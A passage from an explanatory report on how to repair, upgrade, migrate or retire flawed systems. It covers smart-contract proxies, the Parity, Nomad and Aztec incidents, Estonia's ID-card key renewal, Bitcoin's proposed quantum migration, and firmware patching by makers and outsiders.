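To upgrade, the developer deploys a new logic contract, and whoever holds the upgrade role replaces the address stored in the proxy. The next call runs the new code. The old logic contract remains on the chain, but the proxy no longer uses it. Ethereum's *ERC-1967* standard specifies where a proxy should store the logic contract's address and the address of the admin allowed to change it, so that outside tools can find both.

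Some repairs are still impossible, because nobody can change the proxy itself and the new code must use the existing data layout. CSIRO's *Proxy (aka Contract Relay)* notes that if the layout has to change, the developer must deploy a new proxy and move the data. In one common variant, the function that performs upgrades is part of the replaceable code, so a careless upgrade can delete it and make the contract immutable. The sample code in ERC-1967 guards against this by testing that the new version can switch back to the old one before the upgrade takes effect.

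### The two arguments

The argument for immutability has three premises. Users of an immutable contract don't have to trust anyone, because no one can change the rules. Thieves have no upgrade key to steal, and stolen keys accounted for much of the money lost in 2026. And no later change can add a flaw to code that has already survived years of attack.

The second premise is true by definition, but the other two need qualifying. An immutable exchange may hold tokens that their issuers can change, so its users still depend on those issuers. Its environment can also change, as new tokens and contracts interact with code that its developers tested only against the old ones.

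The case for upgradeability is that programs have flaws and attackers keep getting better at finding them, so code that nobody can repair becomes easier to attack even though it doesn't change. Some very small programs may be exceptions because they have no exploitable flaw. But a program's record of surviving attacks is weaker evidence of its safety after a jump in attack capability, because the earlier attackers had worse tools.

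A simple comparison shows where the two arguments really part. Let f be the yearly chance that thieves rob the contract through a flaw in its original code if nobody repairs it, and s the share of those thefts that an upgrade would prevent. Let k be the yearly chance that someone steals or abuses the upgrade power, and u the chance that an upgrade adds a flaw that thieves then use. If the chances are small and each theft costs about the same, upgradeability is worth having when:

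f × s > k + u

Suppose, using invented numbers, that f is 4%, s is one half, and k and u add up to 1.5%. The upgrade power then removes 2 percentage points of risk and adds 1.5, so it is barely worth having. If better tools double f to 8% and nothing else changes, it removes 4 points, and the case for it is much stronger. But the same tools may let thieves strike before the owner knows about the flaw. If s falls to a tenth while f stays at 8%, the upgrade power removes only 0.8 points, and the immutable contract is safer. A jump in attack capability therefore favours upgradeability only if owners can still find out about flaws and act in time.

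### The Parity library

Parity Technologies made a wallet that could require several signatures on each payment. Each wallet was a thin contract that passed its calls to a shared library containing the working code. On 19 July 2017 thieves exploited a flaw that let a stranger take ownership of a wallet. Parity deployed a corrected library the next day, but anyone could still become the owner of the library itself, according to Parity's alert, quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum Parity Hack May Impact ETH 500,000 or $146 Million*.

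A user of the code-sharing site GitHub pointed this out in early August, according to the law firm Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted*. The security company Sophos reports that Parity interpreted the suggestion as an enhancement and left it for a later regular update. On 6 November someone using the name devops199 took ownership of the library and then destroyed it, apparently without understanding what it was. This left 513,774 ether, then worth about $155 million, stuck in 587 wallets, where nobody could move it.

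This case supports arguments both for and against upgradeability. The library had an owner role that could destroy it, and it would have survived without that role. But although the wallets relied on a shared library, as proxies do, they had no way to replace it. Its address was fixed in their code, as HackerNoon's *Parity Wallet Hack 2* explains. If the address had been replaceable, each wallet's owners could have pointed it to a working copy.

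The case also shows how hard it is to add upgradeability after deployment. In December 2017 Parity proposed changing Ethereum's rules to let developers put new code at the address of a destroyed contract. Hacking Distributed's *Ether Resurrection* (2017) pointed out that the developer of any contract that could self-destruct would then be able to bring it back with different code, which users who had paid into the contract had never agreed to.

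A narrower proposal, *EIP-999*, would have restored only this one library, in patched form. Opponents objected that an exception would set a precedent, and that a company with so much money at stake would have a strong incentive to bribe the people deciding. One wrote that Ethereum "is as immutable as you design it to be". Crowdfund Insider reported that holders of ether voted against the change in April 2018. In 2024 Ethereum's developers restricted the instruction that had destroyed the library, so the same accident can no longer happen to a contract already in use.

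### The Nomad bridge

Nomad, whose bridge moved assets between blockchains, introduced a fatal flaw while repairing its code. The fullest account, the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc*, alleges that Nomad added inadequately tested code in June 2022 in response to a security audit. The 21 June update interacted with a setting already stored in the contract, causing the bridge from then on to accept messages it should have rejected.

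Thieves began to exploit the flaw on 1 August. As the method spread, hundreds of near-identical transactions emptied the bridge of about $186 million within hours. Nomad first heard of the theft from a social media user, and its lead engineers debated whether the screenshots were fake. The bridge had no kill switch, and one of the engineers Nomad relied on for the response was on a plane, sending code to a colleague by chat. Nomad later recovered about $37.5 million. In December 2025 the FTC announced a proposed settlement requiring Nomad to set up a security programme and return recovered money to users.

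The flaw would not have existed if Nomad had left the code alone. But the audit had given Nomad a reason to change it, and the complaint doesn't explain how serious the original problem was, so we can't tell from it whether the unrepaired bridge would have been safer. A reviewer who read only the new code might also have missed the flaw, because it depended partly on the old data. The bad code was live for 41 days before anyone exploited it, which suggests that few people were checking Nomad's upgrades.

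### Uniswap's first version

Uniswap, an exchange on Ethereum, launched in November 2018 with contracts that nobody could upgrade or pause. A security review that December described a weakness in how the exchange handled one unusual kind of token, but the developers could not fix the deployed contracts. In April 2020 thieves used the weakness to take roughly $300,000 from a pool holding such a token.

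The loss was small because pools of ordinary tokens did not have the problem. The developers built a protection into the second version, which they released in May 2020 as a new set of contracts. This version also has immutable trading code, and it held large deposits for years without a known theft through that code.

Uniswap's survival is good evidence that immutability can work for a small, simple program whose developers are willing to replace it. It is weaker evidence about immutable contracts in general, since people remember Uniswap partly because it survived. Uniswap also had no upgrade key to steal, a benefit that incident lists don't show.

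### How many contracts are upgradeable

Upgradeable contracts are hard to count. *A Comprehensive Survey of Upgradeable Smart Contract Patterns* (2023) found that about 70% of the contracts first flagged as upgradeable proxies in its sample were false positives. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues, 2025) identified proxies by their behavior in past transactions rather than by appearance. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) sorted 44 million contracts by type. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (2024) examined 60.3 million but left out the copies that other contracts produce automatically, which can number in the millions.

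| Study | Result |
|---|---|
| Ebrahimi and colleagues, 50.8 million contracts up to September 2022 | 14.2% were proxies, and 32.2% of those allowed upgrades, or about 4.6% of all contracts |
| *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design*, 44 million contracts | 3% were upgradeable proxies |
| *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications*, data up to June 2023 | 43,650 contracts of the proxy type, holding more than 736,000 ether |

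The first two results agree fairly well, and the third looks much smaller mainly because it excludes duplicates. All three count contracts without weighting them by importance. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that people use proxies more than other contracts, so upgradeable contracts matter more than a share of 3% or 5% suggests.

Few owners of upgradeable smart contracts ever upgrade them. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) found that only 583 of 32,186 Ethereum proxies, or 1.8%, had changed their code. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher rate for Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, where 83,085 of 830,387 upgradeable contracts, or 10%, had changed theirs. But that study began with contracts that had already run code from more than one other contract, which excluded most of those that had never changed, so 10% is probably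 too high for upgradeable contracts as a whole.

The power to upgrade a system can be worth having even if it is rarely used, but most users then bear the risk of a stolen or abused key year after year without ever receiving a repair.

Users also can't easily tell which contracts have changed. Only 30% of the upgraded contracts followed the common proxy standards, and the two main websites for inspecting contracts failed to recognise 64,273 of the 83,085. On Ethereum, Wang and colleagues found 319 contracts for which the website displayed the wrong code. A developer can cause this deliberately by storing the address of harmless code where the website reads it and the real address somewhere else.

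### What goes wrong in upgrades

Wang and colleagues also collected 37 security incidents connected with upgrades, involving more than $400 million. Fourteen were malicious upgrades, in which someone with control of the contract replaced its code to steal its funds. Most of these began with stolen keys. Another 12 came from mistakes in the new code, such as a permission check written backwards. In seven, the new version clashed with the old data or with other contracts, and four came from contracts that their developers had not set up properly.

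An incompatible upgrade can do damage even without an attacker. In May 2023, an upgrade at Aave, a lending service, removed a function that other contracts relied on, which froze about $110 million for a week.

The $400 million is a poor measure of the losses from upgradeability. It includes that temporary freeze and the $155 million in the Parity wallets, which have a fixed library address and so don't meet Wang and colleagues' own definition of upgradeable. The malicious upgrades, with losses of about $115 million, are a fairer measure of k, the risk from the upgrade power itself. Calculating a true rate would also require the number of thefts that upgrades prevented, which nobody seems to have counted.

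The chance that an upgrade adds a flaw, u, is just as hard to find. In *USCSA*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) built a tool that compares a contract's code before and after an upgrade and tries to trace each flaw to a change. The tool found 4,872 flaws in 3,546 upgradeable contracts. They write that upgrades often introduce flaws, but don't report how many of the 4,872 came from an upgrade.

Contracts often share the same code. Wang and colleagues found that about 65,000 upgraded contracts on Ethereum had only about 7,100 distinct histories of code changes among them. A single upgrade can therefore protect thousands of wallets or break them.

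### Signers, votes and delays

Owners can limit the upgrade power by dividing it among several signers, so that one stolen key is not enough. In 2024, thieves robbed Radiant Capital by compromising several signers. Signers who work for one company, with similar computers and habits, offer much less protection than the same number of independent signers.

A project can also require a vote by its token holders. This makes it harder for a few insiders to act alone, but votes take days or longer, and a few people may still control the outcome. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) studied the voting contracts of the 48 such projects with the largest treasuries. It found that common features, such as requiring holders to register tokens before voting or letting them delegate their votes, can concentrate power. Of the 14 malicious upgrades,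 two went through a vote, including one at Curio that cost about $16 million.

The third limit is a timelock, an enforced delay between announcing a change and its taking effect. Users who dislike the change can withdraw in the meantime. *ERC-3561* (Porter, 2021), a proposal that has since stalled, would build the delay into the proxy itself, so that even an anonymous developer could not replace the code immediately.

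*Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) points out that a delay before a change takes effect protects users only if somebody notices an unsafe change and has the power to veto it, or if users leave. To let users leave in time, the delay has to be longer than a withdrawal takes. On some rollups (networks that process transactions in bundles and record the results on Ethereum), a withdrawal through the official route takes about a week, so two days' notice is too short.

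*Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) used July 2025 data from the monitoring site L2BEAT and found that 111 of 129 rollup projects, or 86%, could upgrade instantly without giving users a chance to exit. Foundations or token holders usually control the keys through a group of signers. The count weights all projects equally, so it is a poor measure of how much money is exposed. Few of the 32 incidents that Ishmaev and colleagues collected from 2022 to 2025 reflected the danger of instant upgrades, but they still treat it as a high priority because a single bad upgrade could take everything before users could react.

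### When the delay protects the thief

*Upgrading smart contracts* acknowledges that timelocks make it harder to patch flaws quickly. The larger problem is that announcing a fix may reveal the flaw. If the new code is public during the delay, anyone can compare it with the old code and see what the developer is trying to fix, while the flaw is still unpatched.

The danger depends on how fast attackers can work out the flaw from the repair. A two-day delay is fairly safe if that takes a skilled person two weeks, but far too long if a model can help an expert do it in an afternoon. In terms of the comparison above, a timelock lowers k, because users can escape a malicious upgrade, but it also lowers s, because some repairs arrive too late. As exploits become easier to develop, the timelock lowers s further, while its effect on k changes little.

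The best solution is for different people to control pausing and repairing the contract. A guardian who can only pause it acts at once, and the repair then waits out the full delay while the flawed function is off. This works only if the pause can disable the flawed function and users can tolerate the interruption, which is hard in a lending market while prices are moving.

Some projects instead let a small emergency council upgrade the code without any delay. The timelock then doesn't protect users from anyone who can win over enough council members or steal their keys. A project with such a council guarantees users no notice, even if it advertises a seven-day delay. Users should look for the fastest route to a code change, because attackers will look for it too.

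### Updates for devices

Updatable devices raise the same questions, although the maker usually has the role of a contract's admin. The maker signs new firmware with a secret key, and the device holds the matching public key and installs only firmware with a valid signature. This stops a stranger on the network from replacing the code, but it fails if the maker loses control of the secret key or the device can't protect the part that checks signatures.

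An old version of the firmware still has a valid signature, even if it contains a flaw that the maker has since fixed. Without further protection, an attacker could install it and bring the flaw back. Makers prevent this with rollback protection, in which the device records the lowest version it will accept and can only raise that number. Contracts have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues found 1,867 upgrades that returned a contract to code it had used before, which may have restored old flaws.

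In a plant, rollback protection can prevent engineers from returning to the firmware that worked if a new version makes a pump controller misbehave. A sensible design raises the minimum allowed version only after the operator has confirmed that the new firmware runs properly.

Signatures don't help when attackers get into the maker's own production process. In 2020, attackers whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence inserted malicious code into Orion, a network management program, while its maker, SolarWinds, was assembling the software. SolarWinds therefore signed the result and sent it out as a normal update. Up to 18,000 customers installed it. The attackers then chose a much smaller number to break into further, including nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies.

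Only customers who had kept their software updated were exposed. But waiting a few weeks to update would not have helped much, because the malicious updates began in March and nobody announced the compromise until December. As with a timelock, a delay helps only if someone uses it to inspect the code. Testing an update on a few machines catches faults that appear quickly, but the malicious code was designed to stay inactive for about two weeks after installation.

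Device owners can usually refuse an update and keep the old firmware, while a proxy's new code applies to all users at once, and a user who objects can only leave. However, proxy upgrades are recorded publicly, and anyone with the skill can inspect the new code. Few owners of a router or a pump controller could inspect a firmware file.

None of this makes a strong case for devices without updates. SolarWinds was a rare and expensive operation, while ordinary criminals could exploit the flaws that Mirai and WannaCry used. Deutsche Telekom could end its router outage in 2016 only because it had an update channel, and European law will soon require makers of most connected products to supply security updates. The channel is still a way into every device it serves, so a plant should treat the computer that delivers firmware as one of its most sensitive machines. That computer needs to connect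 to the controllers only while someone is installing an update.

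## Migration, replacement and retirement

When a flawed system cannot be repaired, the people who depend on it can still move their money, data or work to a newer one. The old system keeps its flaw, but ideally it no longer holds anything worth attacking.

In a voluntary migration, the old system keeps working and each user decides whether and when to move. In a forced migration, whoever controls the old system sets a date after which it stops working for anyone who hasn't moved. In a retirement, the operator stops running or maintaining the system, whether or not a replacement exists.

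| | Who must act | What happens to those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary migration | Each user | They keep using the flawed system at their own risk |
| Forced migration | Whoever controls the system, then each user | They lose access until they move, or permanently |
| Retirement | The operator, then anyone with something left inside | They depend on a system that nobody looks after |

Unlike a pump controller, which a plant can unplug, a smart contract normally keeps accepting calls after its developers have left, so the only reliable way to retire one is to move out all the assets it holds.

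### A voluntary migration from Tornado Cash

On 6 December 2026, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, warned that the elliptic curve BN254, a mathematical structure used in cryptography, is no longer secure. Several privacy services rely on BN254 to check that withdrawals are legitimate. The largest is Tornado Cash, which hides the link between a deposit and a later withdrawal. It held about $491 million, according to White's *Assume it's cooked*, and nobody can change its contracts.

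The Ethereum Foundation didn't explain the weakness or what an attack would cost. Justin Drake, one of its researchers, wrote separately that there was a "material chance" of a single forged proof draining Tornado Cash. The Foundation asked users to withdraw over the coming weeks, but added "do not panic and do not rush". *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the Foundation considers the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets safe.

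Nobody has any power over the system in this migration. The Foundation can't pause the contracts or set a closing date. It could message every address that has made a deposit, since deposits are public, but the service hides which depositors have already withdrawn. Some depositors will never hear the warning, and others have lost the secret codes they need to withdraw. Their money will stay in the contracts for as long as Ethereum runs. Attackers have heard the warning too, although Drake expects that only those with large resources could act on it now.

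### How Aztec Connect closed

Aztec Connect was a rollup that let people use Ethereum's financial services without revealing what they held. Its developer, Aztec Labs, ran the sequencer, the computer that bundled its transactions.

Aztec announced the closure in March 2023, saying it couldn't support the product while building its successor (*A giant leap toward a fully programmable encrypted zkRollup*, 2023). Deposits stopped that month. Users could withdraw without fees for a year, after which the company would switch off its sequencer and give up its powers over the contract. It did so in April 2024, according to Blockaid's *$2.19M Drained on Aztec* (2026), so that users could keep withdrawing without its help.

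On 14 June 2026 a thief took about $2.19 million from the contract. The contract's check on each bundle covered something different from what it then paid out, so the thief could withdraw money that nobody had deposited. Blockaid, a security company, had noticed the thief's preparations six minutes earlier, but no one could pause the contract. Early the next day someone used the same flaw to take about $88,000 more.

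On 17 June another thief emptied an older Aztec payments product of about $2.2 million. The Block's *Aztec investigates $2 million exploit of deprecated payments product* (2026) reports that Aztec had retired the product in 2022 and held no keys to it. The flaw was in the emergency exit, a function meant to let users withdraw if the operator disappeared. According to Rekt's *Aztec Bridge*, the developers had removed the flawed component from their source code years before, but the contract on the blockchain still accepted it, so a researcher who read only the current source code would have missed the flaw.

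Thieves stole from other abandoned contracts at about the same time. The Defiant's *Aztec Connect Drained of $2.1M Through Deprecated Contract Three Years After Shutdown* lists $1.34 million taken from retired pools at the exchange Raydium and $7.3 million from old contracts made with DxSale, a token-locking service.

Some of the money probably belonged to people who had lost access to their wallets, so the theft made little practical difference to them. Others had tried to leave and failed. The record doesn't show how the roughly $4.4 million was split between the two groups, but Rekt's *Aztec Connect* found no plan to compensate either group.

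### What an orderly closure would have needed

Users of Aztec Connect had about a year's notice, which is generous, but users of the older product had a much less clear warning. In *Is it normal that the blockchain has not been producing blocks* (2024), a thread on Aztec's forum, they complained that the system had processed nothing since 12 January 2024. One had expected it to run until 31 March. An Aztec representative replied that this date applied to Aztec Connect, that a migration guide had been online since June 2022, and that the old site had announced that it would close in July 2023. The user insisted that the older product had never had a deadline.

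Both products had almost the same web address, so the confusion is understandable. A closure notice needs to identify the product in a way its users will recognise, give a single date, and reach people who no longer visit the site. Deposits into these systems came from public Ethereum addresses, so Aztec could have messaged each one. But thieves use the same method to lure people to fake sites, so a careful user might have ignored the message.

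Aztec gave far less time when it closed a system with a known flaw. In March 2026 it disclosed a critical vulnerability in V4, the version of its current network then in use, but kept the details private. That June it told V4 users to withdraw before the 25th, when a vote on the next version would make the flaw public. The Defiant's *Aztec Tells V4 Users to Withdraw Before June 25* (2026) appeared two days before the deadline and warned that withdrawing could take some time. Aztec had always described V4 as experimental, but users needed a firm withdrawal date in March, when it disclosed the vulnerability.

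Aztec had warned that withdrawing after March 2024 would be "highly technical", because users would have to run its software themselves or rely on volunteers. Several users of the older product couldn't manage it. One with 0.26 ether tried twice and got stuck at the same step. Another's attempt crashed. Aztec's staff prepared a version that would run on a rented computer, but users reported in *Halted blocks for 1 month* that no suitable machine was available. The set-up was configured to use more computing power than the free service allowed. In *Aztec Connect Sunset* (2023), a user who tried to run the newer system complained of missing files and no proper guide.

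These are a few posts by people in difficulty, and people who left smoothly had little reason to write. They do suggest that, before switching anything off, an operator should have several strangers with ordinary computers try to withdraw using only the published instructions. If they fail, the operator isn't ready to stop. Small balances need an especially easy exit, because an owner will sensibly abandon a few hundred dollars rather than spend a weekend withdrawing it. One user had delayed leaving because of high network fees.

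**Unclaimed money.** Some people will leave money in a retired smart contract however often they are notified. When a bank closes, someone takes over its obligations, and in many places dormant accounts eventually pass to a public body from which the owner can still claim the money. A smart contract has no such successor unless its developers arrange one.

The simplest way to return leftover balances is to send each one back to the address it came from. Aztec Connect hid who owned what, so Aztec Labs probably couldn't have done this even with full control. With that control, it could have moved everything into a smaller contract that only paid claims. That contract would still have needed to check private ownership, which was the complicated part, but it would have had less code for an attacker to search for flaws.

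A daily withdrawal limit would also have helped. If $2.2 million remained and no more than $44,000 could leave each day, a thief would need 50 days to take it all, and honest owners could withdraw in the meantime. The limit would protect the rest of the money only if someone could stop the thief.

Aztec kept its keys during the year of withdrawals, which allowed it to fix a critical flaw that someone reported in the same code in 2023. Aztec paid a $450,000 reward for the report. It changed the contract once more on 10 April 2024 and gave up its powers the same month, so code that had run for a few weeks at most became permanent. The security company BlockSec found that this last change had no outside audit. It is unclear whether the change introduced the flaw that the thief used.

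A safer order would have been:

1. Make the last code change and have outsiders review it.
2. Leave the new code running for several months, with a reward for anyone who finds a flaw, while the upgrade key still works.
3. Give up the upgrade key.
4. Keep a key that can only pause the contract until the balance is close to zero.

The pause-only key might not have stopped the main theft. Aztec Labs noticed it four minutes after it happened, so only an automatic system acting on Blockaid's warning could have been fast enough. A person could easily have stopped the second thief, who arrived more than 15 hours later. On 17 June the first of three transactions took over 90% of the money, so a person would probably have saved very little.

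The larger drawback of giving up the upgrade key was that nobody could repair the contract for the next two years, even if someone found the flaw and wanted to help. But keeping the key would have meant paying people to guard it and answer reports for a product with no income, and the company had closed the product to avoid that work. Thieves could also have stolen the key.

An operator should also list every other permission that will remain after the closure. According to Rekt, someone took the last $1,300 or so from the older product through an operator account that came from a standard set of developer test accounts. Aztec's staff or contractors may have registered the account deliberately in 2024 so that anyone could keep withdrawals going, but the account also gave thieves another way in.

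Many services ask users to approve a contract to move their tokens, and the approval lasts until the user cancels it. White, in *Magic Eden users lose NFTs and $1.8 million in wETH*, describes thieves who exploited old approvals for a payment system that the marketplace Magic Eden had stopped using in late 2024. The victims had nothing deposited in the old system. A closing service therefore has to ask its users to cancel their approvals as well as withdraw their money.

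### Estonia's identity cards

Estonians use a state identity card to sign documents, log in to public services and vote online. A chip on the card holds a secret key, and a certificate links the matching public key to the holder. In August 2017 a Czech-led research team told the Estonian authorities that software in the chips generated weak keys, so someone with enough computing power could work out a secret key from the public one and impersonate the cardholder. The flaw affected about 750,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people.

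Nobody could correct the flawed software on the cards already in use. But the chips could generate a different type of key with code that didn't have the flaw, and the cards could receive new certificates over the internet. The government announced the problem on 5 September, restricted access to the database of public keys and prepared the switch to the new keys. Remote renewal opened in late October.

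On the night of 3 November the government suspended the old certificates, which made a voluntary migration compulsory. The renewal service worked poorly in the first days, and the authorities gave priority to people such as doctors who needed the card for their work. Everyone else could renew online or at a police office until the end of March 2018, when the old certificates became permanently invalid. Most people who used the card online renewed in time. A large minority of the cards never got new certificates, probably because many of their holders didn't use the digital functions. No case of misuse has become public.

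The government had advantages that Aztec Labs lacked. It knew who held every card and could reach them through the press, by email and at police offices. It could also test how well renewal worked before making it compulsory. Most importantly, people who renewed late lost very little, because their card remained valid as an identity document and renewal restored its other functions. A government can reasonably set a tight deadline if missing it causes only inconvenience.

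The episode also shows the value of having a second method already in place. If the chips had supported only the weak type of key, Estonia would have had to make and distribute 750,000 new cards, which would have taken many months.

### Bitcoin's old signatures

Spending bitcoin requires a digital signature made with the owner's secret key. An attacker with a sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate the secret key from the matching public key and steal the coins. The public keys for many Bitcoin addresses are already visible, either because the address uses an early format or because the owner has spent from it before. About a quarter of all bitcoin was exposed in this way in early 2025.

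In July 2025 the Bitcoin engineer Jameson Lopp and several co-authors proposed a forced migration, now known as BIP-361. It would begin after Bitcoin had adopted a quantum-resistant type of address. About three years later, the network would refuse new payments to the old types. About two years after that, it would refuse the old signatures themselves, and coins still protected by them could no longer move. Lopp and his co-authors also suggested a later recovery procedure, in which owners would prove they hold the list of words from which a modern wallet derives its keys. The oldest coins date from before such lists existed, so their owners could not use this procedure.

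Opponents regard a freeze as confiscation. People may be late because they are ill, in prison, or heirs who don't yet know what they have inherited. Bitcoin's appeal rests partly on the promise that nobody can take an owner's coins, and opponents fear that a first freeze would make a second one easier. *Nine Bitcoin Developers Target January 2027 Deadline For Quantum-Resistant Signatures* (Prior, 2026) reports that Michael Saylor, whose company Strategy holds a very large amount of bitcoin, rejects a freeze.

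Supporters reply that the coins will not stay with their owners anyway. Whoever builds the machine first could take them, including coins whose owners lost the keys long ago, and sell them all at once, which would hurt everyone who had moved their coins in time.

A simple comparison shows how much depends on this harm to others. Let q be the chance that thieves become able to forge old signatures while the coins are still there. Let L be the value of coins whose rightful owners are late, and H the harm to everyone else if thieves take and sell all the unmoved coins. A freeze costs the late owners L for certain. Without a freeze, the expected loss is q × (L + H). A freeze therefore reduces the total loss only if:

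q × (L + H) > L

With invented values of $20 billion for L and $60 billion for H, q would have to exceed 25% for a freeze to reduce the loss. If a recovery procedure returned half of L to its owners, the threshold would fall to 12.5%. If H were zero, a freeze without recovery could never reduce the loss. Lost coins don't affect L, since nobody can spend them, but they add to H, which is why supporters of a freeze worry about them.

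The comparison leaves out the damage to Bitcoin's promise, which opponents consider the main harm. It also weighs late owners' losses against everyone else's gains, so people who think property rights rule out such a trade won't accept the result.

The new addresses don't exist yet. On 3 December 2026, nine developers made quantum-resistant signatures their top priority in the *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* (Poinsot et al., 2026). They plan to publish draft proposals by the end of January 2027 for a signature scheme, its integration into Bitcoin and at least one new type of address. They mention recent discoveries that the US government had referred to the day before, but they know of no concrete attack. They leave adoption to Bitcoin's users. Switching off the old signatures, which would force users to migrate, is not on their list and remains a proposal.

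Even the voluntary part of Bitcoin's migration will be slow. Smith (2026), in *Bitcoin’s Quantum Upgrade Faces a Bigger Migration Problem*, expects higher fees and new record-keeping duties for wallets, and lists moving the existing coins without effectively seizing any among the biggest difficulties. In 2024, researchers at the University of Kent estimated that moving all existing coins would take at least 76 days if the network did nothing else. With a quarter of the network's capacity, it would take about ten months, on top of the years developers need to agree on a design and wallet companies need to adopt it.

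### Replacing devices

In May 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a large number of security fixes arriving in a short time, and to replace whatever cannot be updated. These fixes can make discontinued devices easier to attack. A maker's current and discontinued models often share code, so attackers can use a fix for the current model to learn where to look in the old one.

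The CISA directive of February 2026 gives US federal civilian agencies one year to replace unsupported edge devices and two years to set up a process for finding devices before their support ends, which should make later replacements less hurried. The directive doesn't bind states, hospitals or water utilities. The main deadline, for replacing devices, falls in February 2027, so there are no results yet.

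The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of products sold from 11 December 2027 to handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected time in use if that is shorter. The period must reflect how long people can reasonably expect to use the product, and the Act's preamble mentions that industrial control systems often stay in use for much longer than five years. Buyers must be able to see, before paying, the month and year in which support ends, which would have helped users of the abandoned smart-home app.

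The Act does little for equipment already installed. Its support rules cover older products only if someone substantially modifies them. Since September 2026 makers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, including flaws in older products, but reporting a flaw doesn't fix it. A town with a twenty-year-old controller benefits from the support rules only when it buys a new one.

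### Cost, speed and who pays

The best-documented large replacement of network equipment is the American removal of Huawei and ZTE devices from small telephone and internet companies. The government ordered it because it distrusted the two Chinese makers, but replacing unpatchable devices would involve similar work. Congress provided $1.9 billion in 2020. By 2022 the companies' approved costs had reached nearly $5 billion, so the government could reimburse only about 40% of them. Congress did not cover the shortfall until December 2024, and many companies could not finish the work in the meantime.

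Much of the cost of replacing a device is labor, because staff have to survey each site, reconfigure the surrounding systems, test the new equipment and keep the service running during the change. These costs may be higher for an industrial controller, because engineers also have to transfer its program and check that the process it controls is still safe.

Paying the maker for continued fixes is usually cheaper in the short run than replacing a system. In 2014 the British government paid Microsoft about £5.5 million for one more year of fixes for Windows XP and some other old products. But this is possible only if the maker still exists and is willing to sell the fixes, and the owner still has to replace the system afterwards.

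Buyers can avoid some of the problem by comparing prices per year of support. Suppose a controller costs $20,000 installed and works for 15 years, but its maker supports it for only five. The owner pays $4,000 for each year of supported use. A $30,000 rival with 15 years of support costs $2,000 a year. A purchasing office that compares only the initial prices will choose the first controller and run it without support for ten years.

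In most of these cases, people who had little say in the original design bore the cost. Aztec's remaining depositors lost their money, and American taxpayers covered most of the cost of removing the Chinese equipment. Estonia renewed its cards at public expense. Its police and border guard later claimed €152 million from the manufacturer, Gemalto, over a separate fault in how it had generated some keys, and settled for €2.2 million in 2021. The Cyber Resilience Act will move part of the cost to makers, who will probably pass it on in their prices, so buyers would pay for support while they can still choose a different product.

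## Repair and rescue by people who do not control the system

Outside intervention means that someone with no authority over a system's code repairs the system or moves what it holds to safety. After Aztec Labs gave up its keys in 2024, anyone who wanted to protect the remaining depositors had to do so without control of the contract. The owner of a router whose maker has gone bankrupt is in a similar position.

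Repairs and rescues by outsiders differ mainly in whose consent is missing. When an owner hires a stranger to patch an abandoned device, only the maker hasn't agreed. A government agency can clean up a computer without asking its owner. Volunteers can take depositors' money out of a flawed smart contract before a thief does. The operators of a blockchain can block or reverse transactions, which affects everyone on the network, including people who never used the contract.

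### Patching a device without its maker

A maker normally fixes firmware by correcting the source code and rebuilding the program. An outsider usually has only the compiled program, the machine instructions that the device runs. Some makers cannot rebuild their programs either. DARPA's *AMP*, which describes a programme of the US military's research agency, notes that companies sometimes lose the exact source code or never record how they built the program from it.

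DARPA's Assured Micropatching programme paid for tools that repair the compiled program directly. A micropatch changes as few bytes as possible, for example to add a missing check on the length of a message. DARPA also wanted a mathematical proof that the rest of the program would behave as before, so that the owner could skip much of the testing. The programme aimed to cut the time to test and install a patch from months to days.

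DARPA's *Assured MicroPatching (AMP) Program* (2025) reports that the programme achieved this for known flaws in embedded systems. It lists partners including the engine maker Cummins, an Army vehicle centre and NASA, but doesn't give the number of machines repaired, so it is hard to tell how far the tools have moved beyond trials. One of the tools, VIBES, proves that a patch makes only the intended change and produces evidence for recertification, according to Draper's *How to Deal with Legacy Software Vulnerabilities*. The proof doesn't show that the engineers understood the flaw correctly.

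*Match & Mend* (Jänich, Sievers and Kinder, 2025) presents a tool for patching the firmware of cheap household devices. This firmware usually contains open-source libraries, whose maintainers publish fixes that the device makers never pass on. The tool compiles the corrected library, finds the part that differs and inserts it into the device's old copy. In 30 firmware images from NETGEAR, TP-Link, D-Link and Tenda, it patched 126 of 131 copies of known flaws, and every patched library still passed its tests.

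Those tests checked whether the library worked but not whether the flaw was gone. A separate benchmark, in which the researchers could also replay an attack, is a better guide to how often the tool removes a flaw. The tool succeeded in 32 of its 42 cases, or 76%.

The method can't repair code that the maker wrote itself. The owner also has to copy the firmware off the device and install the patched version, which a device that accepts only signed firmware will refuse. Jänich and colleagues argue that lax security on cheap devices makes outside repair both necessary and feasible. So a well-designed device can be harder to save after its maker disappears than a badly designed one. A maker that is about to close could prevent this with a final update that lets owners approve firmware themselves.

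### Patching a device while it runs

Even an owner with a good patch may be unable to restart the device. Hotpatching avoids the restart by changing a program while it runs. In *HERA*, Niesler, Surminski and Davi (2021) tried it for devices that must respond within strict time limits. They ran the software of an open-source syringe pump and a heart-rate sensor on a development board, planted a flaw in each, and patched both without interrupting them. They also repaired a real flaw in FreeRTOS, a widely used operating system for small devices.

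*RapidPatch* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2022) runs patches inside a small virtual machine so that one patch can work on many kinds of device. *AutoPatch* (2024) automates the writing of patches. *Patchlings* (Liu, Kulandaivel and colleagues, 2026) adapts hotpatching to the controllers in cars.

| System | What the researchers tested | Delay added | What the device needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
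| HERA | Two medical devices with planted flaws and one real flaw, on one type of board | About 0.2 microseconds | A processor with a suitable debugging unit, and an updater in the firmware |
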